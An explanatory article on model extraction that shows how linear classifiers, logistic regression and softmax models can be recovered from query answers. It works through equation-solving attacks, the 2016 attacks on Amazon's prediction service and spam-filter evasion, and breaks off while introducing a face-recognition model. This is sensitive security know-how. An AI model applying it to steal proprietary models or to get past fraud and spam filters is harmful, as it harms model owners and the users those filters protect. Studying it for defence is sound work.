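# Recovering linear classifiers, logistic regression and softmax models from query access

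## Linear models, query access and what counts as recovery

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum. It multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant, and labels the input positive if the total is above zero. In symbols, an input x with d features is labeled positive when w·x + β > 0, where w is the list of d weights and β is the constant, called the bias. Some authors instead write the rule as w·x > T, where the threshold T equals −β. Many spam filters and credit scorecards are linear classifiers.

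Owners of linear models often give outsiders query access, which means a user can submit inputs and see the model's answers but not its weights. Because the answers depend on so few numbers, someone who chooses the inputs well can work out the weights, which researchers call model extraction. This takes about as many queries as there are weights if the model returns precise scores, and more if it returns only yes-or-no answers.

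Suppose a model has three features, weights w = (2, −1, 4) and bias β = −3. It classifies an input as positive when w·x + β = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃ − 3 is above 0. The input (1, 1, 1) gives 2 − 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 and is positive, while (1, 0, 0) gives −1 and is negative. The input (0, 1, 1) gives exactly 0, so it lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where w·x + β = 0. Here the boundary is a plane that cuts the three axes at 1.5, −3 and 0.75. With d features it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions.

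### Which models are linear, and who still uses them

Logistic regression, the best-known member of the family, passes the total through the logistic function and returns a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), which services report as a confidence score. In the three-feature model, (1, 1, 1) gets a score of 0.881, (1, 0, 0) gets 0.269, and every point on the boundary gets 0.5. The inverse of the logistic function is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), so anyone who sees the score 0.881 can convert it back to the total, 2.

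To get a yes-or-no answer, a model's owner sets a cutoff on the probability, which need not be 0.5. The classifier is linear whatever the cutoff. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that a cutoff on any invertible, monotonic function of a weighted sum is equivalent to a threshold on the sum itself. With a cutoff of 0.2, the three-feature model outputs "positive" when w·x + β is above ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, that is, when 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃ is above 1.61. Changing the cutoff shifts the boundary parallel to itself without changing the weights.

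Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, the paper that began this line of attack, name three linear classifiers common in text filtering. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent given the class, so it adds up one log-ratio per feature. A linear support vector machine picks the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between the two classes of training examples, and it returns a label but no probability. A maximum entropy model is text researchers' preferred name for logistic regression. The three are trained differently, but each trained model consists of d weights and a bias. The softmax model handles more than two classes. It gives each of c classes its own weights and bias, exponentiates the c resulting scores, and divides each exponential by the sum of all c.

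More flexible models usually predict better, but linear models remain in use where somebody has to justify the decision. Consumer lending is the clearest case. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, write that logistic regression had become the industry default by the 1990s and that nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending. They attribute this to its probabilities, its readable coefficients and regulators' acceptance of scorecards. Lenders give up some accuracy by using it. A 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers by Lessmann and colleagues, which they cite, found gains of 3 to 5 points for ensembles on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

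It is less clear whether the law requires linear models. Otto and colleagues mention restrictions on nonlinear predictors in banking, and list the EU's data-protection regulation and the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk among the rules that favour interpretable models. Kanziga and colleagues find no prescribed standard of interpretability in the same EU regulation or in the several African data-protection acts they examined. Linear models are probably used more because they are easy to audit than because the law bans the alternatives.

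A scorecard also shows that "linear" describes the features on which the weights act, which may not be the figures on the application form. In the usual construction, described in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), the lender sorts each characteristic, such as past delinquencies or the share of available credit in use, into categories. Each category gets a weight-of-evidence value, the log-ratio of how common it is among defaulters and among non-defaulters. If a category holds 20 per cent of defaulters and 10 per cent of non-defaulters, its value is ln 2 = 0.69. A fitted coefficient turns each value into points, and the score is their sum. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), the transformation makes the relation between each characteristic and the log-odds of default linear, so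 that a linear model can fit it. Because all raw figures in a category get the same points, the score changes in steps as a raw figure changes.

### What a user may submit and what comes back

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, rank the possible outputs by how much they disclose, from least to most: the label alone, the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. With two classes, the three middle levels are equivalent, because either score determines the other. The precision of the scores also affects how much they disclose. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that among commercial prediction services, BigML returned scores with 5 decimal places and Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Rounding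 a score makes the logit less exact, but it can still be estimated. A score of 0.881 gives a logit of 2.00, while the rounded score of 0.88 gives 1.99.

Some answers come with an explanation. Sudjianto and Burakov note that under Regulation B, the US rule on credit decisions, a lender that refuses an applicant must state specific reasons or disclose the right to obtain them. A counterfactual explanation instead gives the nearest input that would have received the other decision. Suppose the three-feature model rejects (1, 0, 0) and distance is the sum of absolute changes. The shortest way to the boundary is to raise x₃ from 0 to 0.25, so the service returns (1, 0, 0.25).

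The least restrictive service accepts any list of d numbers as a query. If it returns only a class label, learning theorists call this a membership query. Lowd and Meek assume membership queries and start with one known positive and one known negative input. Tramèr and colleagues call a query direct if the user supplies the feature values, and indirect if the user supplies a raw record and the service computes the features. Indirect queries cannot produce some combinations of feature values. For example, if the service turns "colour" into three yes/no features, no record can switch on two of them at once. Amazon's service in 2016 also sorted numeric features into bins by default. In a spam filter whose features each record whether a word is present, no feature can take a value between absent and present.

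Missing features help the attacker. Several of the 2016 services accepted records with blank fields, and Amazon's set the corresponding features to zero. If the attacker leaves all but one field blank, the total depends only on a single weight and the bias.

At the other extreme, some users cannot choose their inputs and have only the model's answers for a fixed set of past records. Otto and colleagues work out which other answers such a set determines, even when it is too small to recover the weights. If two inputs both received a "yes", every point on the line segment between them must also receive a "yes". The paper's formulas extend the region of determined answers well beyond these segments.

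### Why owners want secrecy and what attackers want

The most obvious motive for extracting a model is money. In 2016, Google's service let model owners charge other users a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and a customer who can rebuild the model no longer has to pay. A provider that hopes to earn back the cost of training through query fees loses revenue in the same way. Extraction can also help attackers evade spam, fraud and intrusion filters. For example, a spammer who knows a filter's weights knows which words to add to a message. Tramèr and colleagues also treat extraction as a stepping stone to attacks that infer facts about training examples, since these often work better once the attacker has the parameters.

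These motives call for different degrees of success. The strictest goal is exact recovery, meaning parameters that reproduce the target's output on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues call this functionally equivalent extraction. They reserve "exact" for identical parameters, a goal they dismiss as a strawman for many neural networks because many parameter settings compute the same function. A looser goal is fidelity, which requires the copy to agree with the target on nearly all inputs of some kind, including those the target gets wrong. Task accuracy requires only that the copy perform the task well. A copy that corrects the target's mistakes would suit a thief who wants a working credit model, but not a fraudster who is looking for those mistakes.

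Lowd and Meek set a different goal. Their spammer has an ideal message, the one that sells best, and a cost for every change to it. The spammer wants the lowest-cost variant that gets past the filter. Suppose the filter is the three-feature model, with "positive" meaning spam, the ideal message is (1, 1, 1), and every unit of change has the same cost. The model's total for the ideal message is 2, and the spammer has to bring it down to 0. This can be done by lowering x₁ by one unit, raising x₂ by two, or lowering x₃ by half a unit. So (1, 1, 0.5) gets through at the lowest cost, and the spammer can find it with only a rough idea of the first two weights.

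Researchers sometimes disagree about which goal an attack has met. Jagielski and colleagues classify the 2016 work on linear models under task accuracy and fidelity. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) credits it with functionally equivalent extraction for completely linear models. The second description fits logistic regression better, because the attacker solves directly for the parameters w and β.

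### Measuring how close a copy comes

Short of exact recovery, a copy f̂ needs a measure of its distance from the target f. Tramèr and colleagues use two, both of the form

R(f, f̂) = (1/|D|) Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)), summed over the inputs x in D,

where d is 0 if the two labels agree and 1 if they differ. For the test error, D is a set of real records held back from training. For the uniform error, D is a sample drawn uniformly from the whole feature space; 10,000 points were enough for stable estimates in their experiments. Neither measure compares the copy with the truth, so a copy can beat the target on the true labels and still show a large test error.

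Uniform error and test error can differ widely. For example, a copy of the three-feature model might miss x₂ entirely and answer "positive" when 2x₁ + 4x₃ is above 3. The copy and target then disagree when 2x₁ + 4x₃ falls between 3 and 3 + x₂. If each feature is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the sum has a constant density of 1/4 in that range, so the chance of disagreement is x₂/4. Averaging over x₂ gives a uniform error of 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. But if x₂ marks something that never occurs in the test records, the test error is zero. Such a copy can be good enough for a thief who serves ordinary customers, but it may fail on the unusual inputs that someone trying to get past a filter is looking for.

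For scores, Tramèr and colleagues replace d with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' lists of class probabilities. With two classes, this is the gap between the two models' scores for either class. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) compare the weights directly. They measure the distance between weight vectors of length 1 and call it the geometric error.

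### What no query can reveal

Fixing the length of w is necessary because labels don't determine it. Multiplying w and β by the same positive number leaves the sign of w·x + β unchanged for every x. A model with weights (4, −2, 8) and bias −6 gives the same label as the three-feature model on every input, so label queries cannot distinguish the two. Exact recovery from labels can therefore only mean recovery up to a positive factor, which papers fix by convention. Scaling w to length 1 gives (0.44, −0.22, 0.87) with bias −0.65. Lowd and Meek instead set the first non-zero weight they find to 1 or −1, which here could give (1, −0.5, 2) with bias −1.5. Otto and colleagues treat hyperplanes as equivalent under any non-zero factor. That is right for the surface, but a negative factor swaps its two sides, and the label of one point off the boundary shows which side is which.

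A user who sees only labels also can't determine the owner's cutoff. A bias of −3 with a cutoff of 0.2 gives the same labels as a bias of −1.61 with a cutoff of 0.5. Even with scores, the user can't detect internal rescaling of the features. If the service divides a feature by 1,000 before weighting it, the weight the user recovers for the raw feature is 1,000 times smaller than the service's own. Tramèr and colleagues observe that this does not hinder the attacker, who can extract the rescaling and the model together as one linear model.

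How much of a model stays hidden depends on which inputs are possible. If the three features can only be 0 or 1, there are eight possible inputs. The three-feature model classifies only (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) as positive. A model with weights (1, −1, 3) and threshold 2.5 gives the same results, although its parameters are not a multiple of the original's. An attacker limited to these eight inputs cannot distinguish the two models, and does not need to in order to evade the filter.

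Scores reveal the scale of the weights. At (1, 1, 1), the model with doubled weights has a total of 4 and a score of 0.982, compared with 0.881 for the original. Larger weights make the score change more steeply as an input moves away from the boundary, so a user who already knows the boundary needs only one precise score away from it to determine the scale.

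## Solving for a logistic regression from its confidence scores

Applying the logit to a confidence score recovers w·x + β, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. With enough of these equations, the user can solve for the whole model without searching for the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues call this an equation-solving attack.

Recovering the example model, with weights (2, −1, 4) and bias −3, takes four queries. The user first submits an input with all features set to zero, then sets one feature at a time to 1.

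| Query | Score returned | Logit | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.0474 | −3 | β = −3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | β + w₁ = −1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.0180 | −4 | β + w₂ = −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.7311 | 1 | β + w₃ = 1 |

The logit in the first row is the bias. Subtracting it from the other three logits gives w = (2, −1, 4). The table's logits were computed from the unrounded scores, but the four-decimal scores printed here give nearly the same result, with weights of 2.000, −0.999 and 4.001 and a bias of −3.001.

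A fifth query can check the result. The recovered model predicts a score of 0.8808 at (1, 1, 1). If the service returns a different score, the user was wrong to assume a logistic regression on these three features.

The scores do not depend on the cutoff that the owner applies to them, so the four answers do not reveal it. If the service also returns a label with each score, a user who knows the weights can find the cutoff by binary search, because they can construct an input with any score. Ten queries narrow the cutoff to within 0.001.

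### Why d + 1 queries are enough and fewer are not

Suppose the user submits m inputs x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵐ⁾, receives the scores p₁, …, pₘ, and converts them to logits z₁, …, zₘ. The equations are

β + w·x⁽ⁱ⁾ = zᵢ, for i = 1, …, m.

The d weights and the bias make d + 1 unknowns. We put a 1 in front of each input, so that query i becomes the row (1, x⁽ⁱ⁾), and stack the rows into a matrix A. The system is then Aθ = z, where θ = (β, w). If m = d + 1 and the rows are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, then A has an inverse and θ = A⁻¹z is the only solution.

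The rows are independent when the inputs do not all lie on one hyperplane. In the running model, this means the four inputs must not share a plane. If the user had asked about (1, 1, 0) instead of (0, 0, 1), all four inputs would have had x₃ = 0. The fourth answer would have been predictable from the first three (−1 + (−4) − (−3) = −2) and would have revealed nothing about w₃. Tramèr and colleagues state the condition as linear independence of the inputs themselves, but d + 1 vectors of length d cannot be linearly independent, so the condition has to apply to the vectors with the 1 in front.

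With d queries or fewer, A has fewer rows than columns, so some nonzero vector (b, v) satisfies b + v·x⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0 for every query x⁽ⁱ⁾. Adding any nonzero multiple of (b, v) to (β, w) gives a different model with the same totals, and therefore the same scores, on every query, so infinitely many models fit the answers.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help either. If an attacker runs such an attack once against the target and once against another model that fits all d of the target's answers, the first answer is the same both times, so the second query is too, and so on through all d queries. Both runs therefore end with the same guess, which must be wrong for at least one of the two models.

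This lower bound assumes that the weights could be any real numbers, so an attacker who already knows something about them can use fewer queries. If the attacker knew that the bias and weights in the running example were whole numbers between −49 and 49, a single query at (0.01, 0.0001, 0.000001) would be enough. The total would be −3 + 0.02 − 0.0001 + 0.000004 = −2.980096, and the nearest whole number is the bias, −3. Subtracting the bias leaves 0.019904, or 1.9904 hundredths, which rounds to the first weight, 2. Repeating this step gives the other two weights, −1 and 4. Fitted weights are rarely whole numbers, but a lender may well round the points on a scorecard.

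### Random inputs and batch queries

The attacker can draw each input at random from a continuous range. The first k inputs lie on a flat surface of at most k − 1 dimensions. If k ≤ d, that surface has zero volume in the d-dimensional feature space, so the next input falls outside it with probability 1. After d + 1 draws, the rows are therefore independent with probability 1.

Yes/no features are different because they allow only finitely many inputs, so random draws can repeat or otherwise give dependent rows. Three such features give eight possible inputs. There are 4,096 ways to draw four of them in order with repeats allowed, and 1,392 of these (34 per cent) give independent rows. Most failures come from repeated draws. When the four inputs are all different, 83 per cent of the choices work. An attacker can draw a few extra inputs or use the four in the table above.

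Since the queries do not depend on the answers, the attacker can choose them all in advance and send them as one batch. The attacker can't do this when searching for the decision boundary, because each step depends on the previous label.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Any d + 1 independent queries would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the service computes and reports each score to a limited number of digits, so some inputs give almost useless equations.

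At x = (0, 0, 10) the running model's total is 37. The service computes 1/(1 + e^−37), where e^−37 is about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Double precision, the standard 64-bit number format, carries only about 16 significant digits, so 1 + 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1. The score is then exactly 1, and its logit is infinite. The same happens for every total above about 36.7, so the user learns only that the total is above that value.

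Scores near 0 lose less precision than scores near 1. At a total of −37 the score is 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and double precision stores it with all its significant digits, so the logit still comes out as −37. At (0, 0, −10), where the total is −43, the score is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ and the attack still works. However, this depends on how the service prints the score, since sixteen significant digits preserve it but five decimal places round it to 0.00000.

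The recovered logit also loses accuracy well before the score reaches 1. A small error δ in the score p becomes an error of about δ/(p(1 − p)) in the logit. This multiplies the error by 4 at a score of 0.5, by about 22,000 at a logit of 10, and by almost 500 million at a logit of 20. If the scores are off by 10⁻¹⁶, a logit of 20 is off by about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and a logit of 30 by about a thousandth.

So the inputs should keep the total near zero, which is hard to ensure without knowing the weights. A feature such as income in dollars can easily push the total past 37. If a score comes back as exactly 1, the attacker can halve the input, which also halves w·x, and query the model again. Some services, such as BigML, gave users the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature, so they could choose inputs of a sensible size without this trial and error.

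Inputs that are too close together cause trouble too. Suppose the user replaces the query (0, 0, 1) with (1, 1, 0.001), which lies only just outside the plane of the other three. The rows are still independent, and

w₃ = [z(1, 1, 0.001) − z(1, 0, 0) − z(0, 1, 0) + z(0, 0, 0)] / 0.001.

The division multiplies any error in the four logits by a thousand. With scores to four decimals, the formula gives w₃ = 2.6, when the true value is 4. The original query gives 4.001 with scores of the same precision. The system that gives 2.6 is ill conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution.

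Extra queries help somewhat. With more than d + 1, the equations may have no exact solution, so the usual approach is least squares, which picks the β and w that minimise Σ(β + w·x⁽ⁱ⁾ − zᵢ)². If the rounding errors are independent, they partly cancel, but halving the error takes four times as many queries. Spreading the inputs out reduces the error with far fewer queries, as the change from 0.001 to 1 in the third feature shows. It also makes sense to multiply each residual by p(1 − p) before squaring, so that scores near 0 or 1, whose logits are the least reliable, have less influence.

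### Local tests on six data sets

Tramèr and colleagues tried the method on six two-class data sets, using public and synthetic records in place of a company's private ones. They removed records with missing values, turned each category into a yes/no feature and rescaled the numeric features to lie between −1 and 1. They trained a logistic regression on a random 70 per cent of the records and attacked it with d + 1 queries.

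The copies gave the same label as the targets on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹ on average. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. These counts follow from the number of features, which was 2 in two of the data sets and 8, 10, 108 and 112 in the others. Rescaling the inputs to between −1 and 1 probably improved accuracy, since it tends to keep the totals small.

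The number of queries did not depend on the number of training records. A model that predicts income from census data was trained on 48,842 records and took 109 queries to recover, while a model that separates edible from poisonous mushrooms was trained on 8,124 records and took 113. A customer can therefore upload a huge data set, let the provider train the model, and recover it with d + 1 predictions. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 113 queries cost less than 6 cents.

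In these tests, the attackers ran the models locally and knew each model's type and how its features had been prepared. For less well-documented targets, Tramèr and colleagues propose a method called extract-and-test. The attacker collects one set of answers for solving and another for checking, then tries each plausible model type and keeps the one whose predictions match the second set. The attacker reuses the same answers for every guess, so a wrong guess takes more computing time but no more queries.

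### The attack on Amazon's service

Amazon's prediction service was a harder target because it altered the inputs before applying the weights. In 2016 it used logistic regression for all classification and did not let users download their models. Tramèr and colleagues used the public interface to attack only models they had trained in their own accounts. They reported their results to the affected providers in February 2016.

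By default, the service one-hot encoded each categorical field, creating one yes/no feature per category and switching on the one that applied. It also used quantile binning, which splits the range of each numeric field into bins holding equal numbers of training records, and created one yes/no feature per bin. The model therefore had a weight for every category and every bin, although the user saw a form with only a few fields.

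An attacker who knows which categories a field allows can reproduce the one-hot encoding. The bin edges are harder to recover because they depend on training data that the attacker has not seen. However, the score stays the same while a numeric input varies within a bin and jumps when the input enters the next one. The attackers therefore found the edges by line search, repeatedly halving the interval in which the score changed.

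Suppose a field runs from 0 to 100 and has a single edge at 37.2. The scores at 0 and 100 differ, so there is an edge between them. The score at 50 matches the one at 100, so the edge is below 50. The score at 25 matches the one at 0, so the edge is above 25. Seventeen halvings locate it to within 0.001. With several edges, the attacker repeats the search in every interval whose two ends give different scores. The search could miss a bin if its two neighboring bins had exactly the same weight, but that is unlikely when the scores have 16 digits.

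With the bins known, the attacker can convert any record into the yes/no features and set up the equations. A second difficulty is that the yes/no features of each field always add up to 1 in a complete record, because exactly one category is switched on. Adding 5 to all the weights of one field and subtracting 5 from the bias therefore leaves the score of every complete record unchanged. However many complete records the attacker submits, there will never be enough linearly independent rows (1, x) to determine the weights and bias uniquely.

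The attackers solved this problem by leaving fields blank, which made the service set those fields' yes/no features to zero. A completely blank record gives the bias, and each record with one field filled in then gives one weight. The attackers had to guess the one-hot encoding and the handling of blanks, since Amazon's documentation explained neither, and they confirmed their guesses by extract-and-test.

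If the service had rejected incomplete records, the weights would have remained ambiguous, but an attacker could still have copied the model's scores. The attacker could set the first weight of each field to zero and solve for the rest, which gives the right score for every record the service accepts. This also takes fewer queries. Two fields with three and four categories have seven weights and a bias, but complete records can determine only six independent numbers, so six queries are enough.

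The attackers extracted four models. Two of them, for handwritten digits and iris flowers, have more than two classes and need more equations. The next section covers these two models.

| Model | Hidden preprocessing | Queries | Time (seconds) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (synthetic points) | Binning | 278 | 28 | $0.03 |
| Digits (handwriting) | None | 650 | 70 | $0.07 |
| Iris (flowers) | Binning | 644 | 68 | $0.07 |
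| Adult (census records) | One-hot encoding and binning | 1,485 | 149 | $0.15 |

All four copies agreed with their targets on every input tested. The Circles model has two input fields, so three queries would have been enough without binning. With binning, the attackers used 278, most of them to find the bin edges, and they reused those answers when solving for the weights. A line search cannot run as one batch because each query depends on the last answer, but at about a tenth of a second per query this made little difference.

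The hidden preprocessing meant the attack needed somewhat more queries, but it did not protect the model. It also leaked information about the private training data, because the bin edges are quantiles that reveal how its values were distributed. Consumer lending scorecards also divide applicants' characteristics into categories, and the same search should find the category limits if the lender returns a precise score.

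### What has changed since 2016

The attack on Amazon's service is now mostly of historical interest because Amazon no longer updates the service or accepts new users for it, according to the AWS documentation page *Requesting Real-time Predictions*.

The interface has hardly changed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all still returned confidence scores for classification. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, the same as in 2016, and Microsoft charged $0.0005. In AWS's documentation, the sample response for a two-class model still includes a score of 0.47380468249320984, and users may still leave out fields they have no value for. Anyone who can query an old model on AWS can probably still extract it in the same way.

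The printed digits may overstate the precision, though. That sample score equals 15,898,247 divided by 2²⁵, to the last digit shown, which suggests that the service computed it in single precision, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, and printed extra digits. The rounding error in the logit would be about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which hardly affects the attack if the inputs are well spread. The larger practical effect is that the attacker has to keep the inputs smaller, because a single-precision score rounds to exactly 1 when the logit reaches about 17, instead of about 37 in double precision.

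### Regression models

A linear regression predicts a number, such as a price, and returns w·x + β directly, so the user can put its answers into the equations without taking a logit. Recovering the model still takes d + 1 queries, but scores near 1 are no longer a problem. At (0, 0, 10), for example, a linear regression with the running model's weights returns 37. AWS's sample answer for a regression model is also a raw value, 15.508452415466309.

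An attacker can recover a linear support vector regression the same way as an ordinary linear regression. Its training ignores errors smaller than a set margin, but the trained model also returns w·x + β, so each query gives a linear equation in w and β. A support vector machine for classification returns only labels, which don't provide such equations.

Computing the answers under encryption does not prevent the attack. Reith, Schneider and Tkachenko (2019), in *Efficiently Stealing your Machine Learning Models*, attacked support vector models behind secure multi-party computation, a family of protocols in which user and server compute an answer together without showing each other their data. These protocols hide the weights during the computation, but the user must still receive the answer, which is all the attack requires. The paper's main example was a system that locates people indoors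 by support vector regression on encrypted data. They obtained a highly accurate copy with 854 queries, which they estimated would cost $0.09 at Amazon's prices and take 7 minutes over the internet. Because that copy was not exact, 854 is not the number of queries needed to recover a linear model exactly, for which d + 1 exact answers are enough.

### What the weights reveal about training

Recovered weights can also reveal how the owner trained the model. Most owners add a penalty for large weights, so that training minimises L(w) + λ‖w‖², where L is the error on the training data, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Choosing λ well can take a lot of computation, because the owner may have to train the model many times with different values. Some services therefore keep λ secret.

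At the minimum the slope of this sum is zero in every direction, so

∇L(w) + 2λw = 0.

Here ∇L(w) lists the slope of the error with respect to each weight. Someone who has the weights and the training data can compute everything in this equation except λ. There is one equation per weight and only one unknown, so least squares gives a single estimate, λ = −(w·∇L(w))/(2‖w‖²).

As a small example, suppose the owner fits a regression with one weight w and no bias to two points, y = 2 at x = 1 and y = 3 at x = 2, using λ = 1. Training minimises (w − 2)² + (2w − 3)² + w², which gives w = 4/3. An attacker who has recovered this weight and knows the two points computes ∇L = 10w − 16 = −8/3, then solves ∇L + 2λw = 0 to get λ = 1. An error of 10⁻⁹ in the weight would shift this result by only about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. For logistic regression, the larger error usually comes from the owner's training program,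 which stops close to the minimum rather than exactly at it.

Most outsiders can't compute λ because they lack the training data, but a customer who uploaded the data and let the service choose λ can. Such a customer could have the service tune a model on a small sample, extract its weights, compute λ, and then order the full training run with λ already set. This avoids paying for tuning on the full data set. It works as long as the best λ for the sample is close to the best λ for all the data.

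An ordinary logistic regression consists of d + 1 numbers fitted to all the training records and doesn't contain the records themselves. Kernel logistic regression, a nonlinear relative, does contain training records, because it scores an input by comparing it with stored examples. Tramèr and colleagues built one from 20 images of handwritten digits and set up 50,000 equations with 1,490 unknowns, treating the stored images as unknown parameters. The solution contained recognisable versions of the training images. No provider offered this type of model at the time.

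## Softmax models with several classes and the last layer of a language model

A linear model with more than two classes computes a class score sᵢ = wᵢ·x + βᵢ for each class i. Two common methods turn these scores into probabilities.

A softmax model computes

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_c)),

and its owner fits the weights of all c classes together. For a one-vs-rest model, the owner trains c separate logistic regressions, each of which separates one class from all the others. The model then rescales their outputs so that they add up to 1:

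pᵢ = σ(sᵢ) / (σ(s₁) + … + σ(s_c)), where σ is the logistic function.

For any number of classes c, a user who sees all c probabilities can recover a softmax model with d + 1 queries, the same number as for logistic regression. A one-vs-rest model takes more queries and a numerical search.

### What the probabilities leave open

A softmax model with one feature x and three classes might have class scores 0, 1 + 2x and −1 + x. Adding 5 − 3x to all three gives a second model, with scores 5 − 3x, 6 − x and 4 − 2x. At x = 1, the first model's scores are 0, 3 and 0, and the second model's are 2, 5 and 2. The second model's exponentials are all e² times as large as the first model's, and so is their sum, so both models return the same probabilities.

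With any number of features, adding a vector v to every class's weights and a number b to every bias multiplies every exponential by e^(v·x + b). This factor cancels in the division, so no query can detect the change. A softmax model with c classes and d features stores c(d + 1) numbers. The d + 1 numbers in v and b can take any values, which leaves (c − 1)(d + 1) numbers for a user to recover.

The attacker can choose one of the equivalent models by fixing the first class's weights and bias at zero, and this copy returns the target's probabilities on every input. With two classes, this leaves only one weighted sum, so the softmax model is an ordinary logistic regression.

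### Solving with log-ratios

Dividing one probability by another removes the sum in the denominator, because all the classes share it. Taking the logarithm then gives

ln(pᵢ/p₁) = sᵢ − s₁ = (wᵢ − w₁)·x + (βᵢ − β₁).

The right-hand side is linear in the unknown differences. Each query gives c − 1 of these equations, one for every class except the first. The equations for one class have d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent inputs determine those unknowns. The same inputs work for every class. Fewer queries are not enough, for the same reason as with two classes.

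The example model has one feature, so two queries are enough.

| Query | Probabilities returned | ln(p₂/p₁) | ln(p₃/p₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.2447, 0.6652, 0.0900 | 1 | −1 |
| x = 1 | 0.0453, 0.9094, 0.0453 | 3 | 0 |

The first row gives the bias differences, 1 and −1. Subtracting it from the second row gives the weight differences, 2 and 1. The table's rounded probabilities are precise enough for this, giving weight differences of 1.999 and 1.000. To check the result, the user can query x = −1, where the recovered model predicts 0.6652, 0.2447 and 0.0900.

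The method needs a usable probability for every class, so the user again has to keep the inputs small enough that no probability rounds to zero. A service that returns only its top few classes is harder to handle, because the user has to find inputs at which each class appears in the answer. The log-ratio of any two returned probabilities is still linear in the input.

### Fitting a copy instead

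In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied models with several classes by minimising the logistic loss, much as in ordinary training, but with the target's probabilities in place of the training labels. They described the equations for these models as non-linear, with no analytic solution, which is true of one-vs-rest models. The equations for softmax models become linear when one takes the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities, but they did not use this step.

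They added a penalty on large weights, which makes the loss strongly convex, so it has a single minimum. Without the penalty, the loss would be flat in some directions, because adding the same vector to every class's weight vector doesn't change any probability. With the penalty, the weight vectors at the minimum sum to zero across the classes.

Their main test was a model that predicts race from census records, with 105 features and 5 classes, and therefore 530 parameters. With 265 queries, the softmax copy gave the same label as the target on 99.96 per cent of the test records and 99.75 per cent of uniformly drawn inputs. With 530 queries, it gave the same label on every input in both sets. Fitting took about three seconds on a laptop.

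Using log-ratios would have taken 106 queries, so the 265 answers contained more than enough information. The last few disagreements probably came from the penalty or from the optimiser stopping early.

On all seven of their data sets with more than two classes, using as many queries as the model has parameters produced a copy whose labels agreed perfectly with the target's and whose probabilities differed from the target's by less than 10⁻⁷. The last column below gives the number of queries that solving with log-ratios would take if the target is a softmax model.

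| Data set | Features (d) | Classes (c) | Queries used, c(d + 1) | Log-ratio queries, d + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs (synthetic) | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Iris | 4 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 5-Class (synthetic) | 20 | 5 | 105 | 21 |
| Steak survey | 40 | 5 | 205 | 41 |
| GSS (social survey) | 101 | 3 | 306 | 102 |
| Adult (race) | 105 | 5 | 530 | 106 |
| Digits | 64 | 10 | 650 | 65 |
| Average | | | 260 | 49 |

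The digits model on Amazon's service also took 650 queries, which cost 7 cents. If it was a softmax model, 65 queries would have been enough, at a cost of less than a cent. The iris model on Amazon took 644 queries instead of 15 because of the service's binning.

At these prices the saving hardly matters. It matters more for models with thousands of features, such as the face-recognition model below.

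### Why one-vs-rest models are harder

In a one-vs-rest model the shared denominator also cancels, but what remains is not linear:

ln(pᵢ/p₁) = sᵢ − s₁ − ln(1 + e^(sᵢ)) + ln(1 + e^(s₁)).

Suppose a one-vs-rest model has the same class scores as before: 0, 1 + 2x and −1 + x. The log-ratio of the second class to the first is 0.380 at x = 0, 0.645 at x = 1 and 0.686 at x = 2. If it were linear, the first two values would put it at 0.909 at x = 2. It falls short because σ(1 + 2x) is already close to 1 at x = 1 and can barely rise further.

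The rescaling makes the parameters harder to recover because it gives every query its own unknown divisor. Without it, the user could take the logit of each of the c logistic outputs and solve c separate logistic regressions with the same d + 1 queries. Because of the divisors, m queries give cm equations in c(d + 1) parameters and m divisors, so m has to be at least c(d + 1)/(c − 1). For the census model that is 133 queries, against 106 for softmax. This only counts the equations, which the user still has to solve numerically. Tramèr and colleagues reached 99.98 per cent agreement with 265 queries and 100 per cent with 530.

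Adding the same vector to every class's parameter vector changes the probabilities of a one-vs-rest model, but not those of a softmax model. A user may therefore be able to recover all c(d + 1) parameters of a one-vs-rest model, whereas softmax probabilities leave d + 1 undetermined.

### A face-recognition model

The largest softmax model that Tramèr and colleagues attacked recognises 40 people from photographs of 92 by 112 pixels. It has 10,304 features and 412,160 weights, not counting the 40 biases. The attackers wanted to reconstruct the faces in the training data by model inversion, which searches for the image that gets the highest probability for a particular person.

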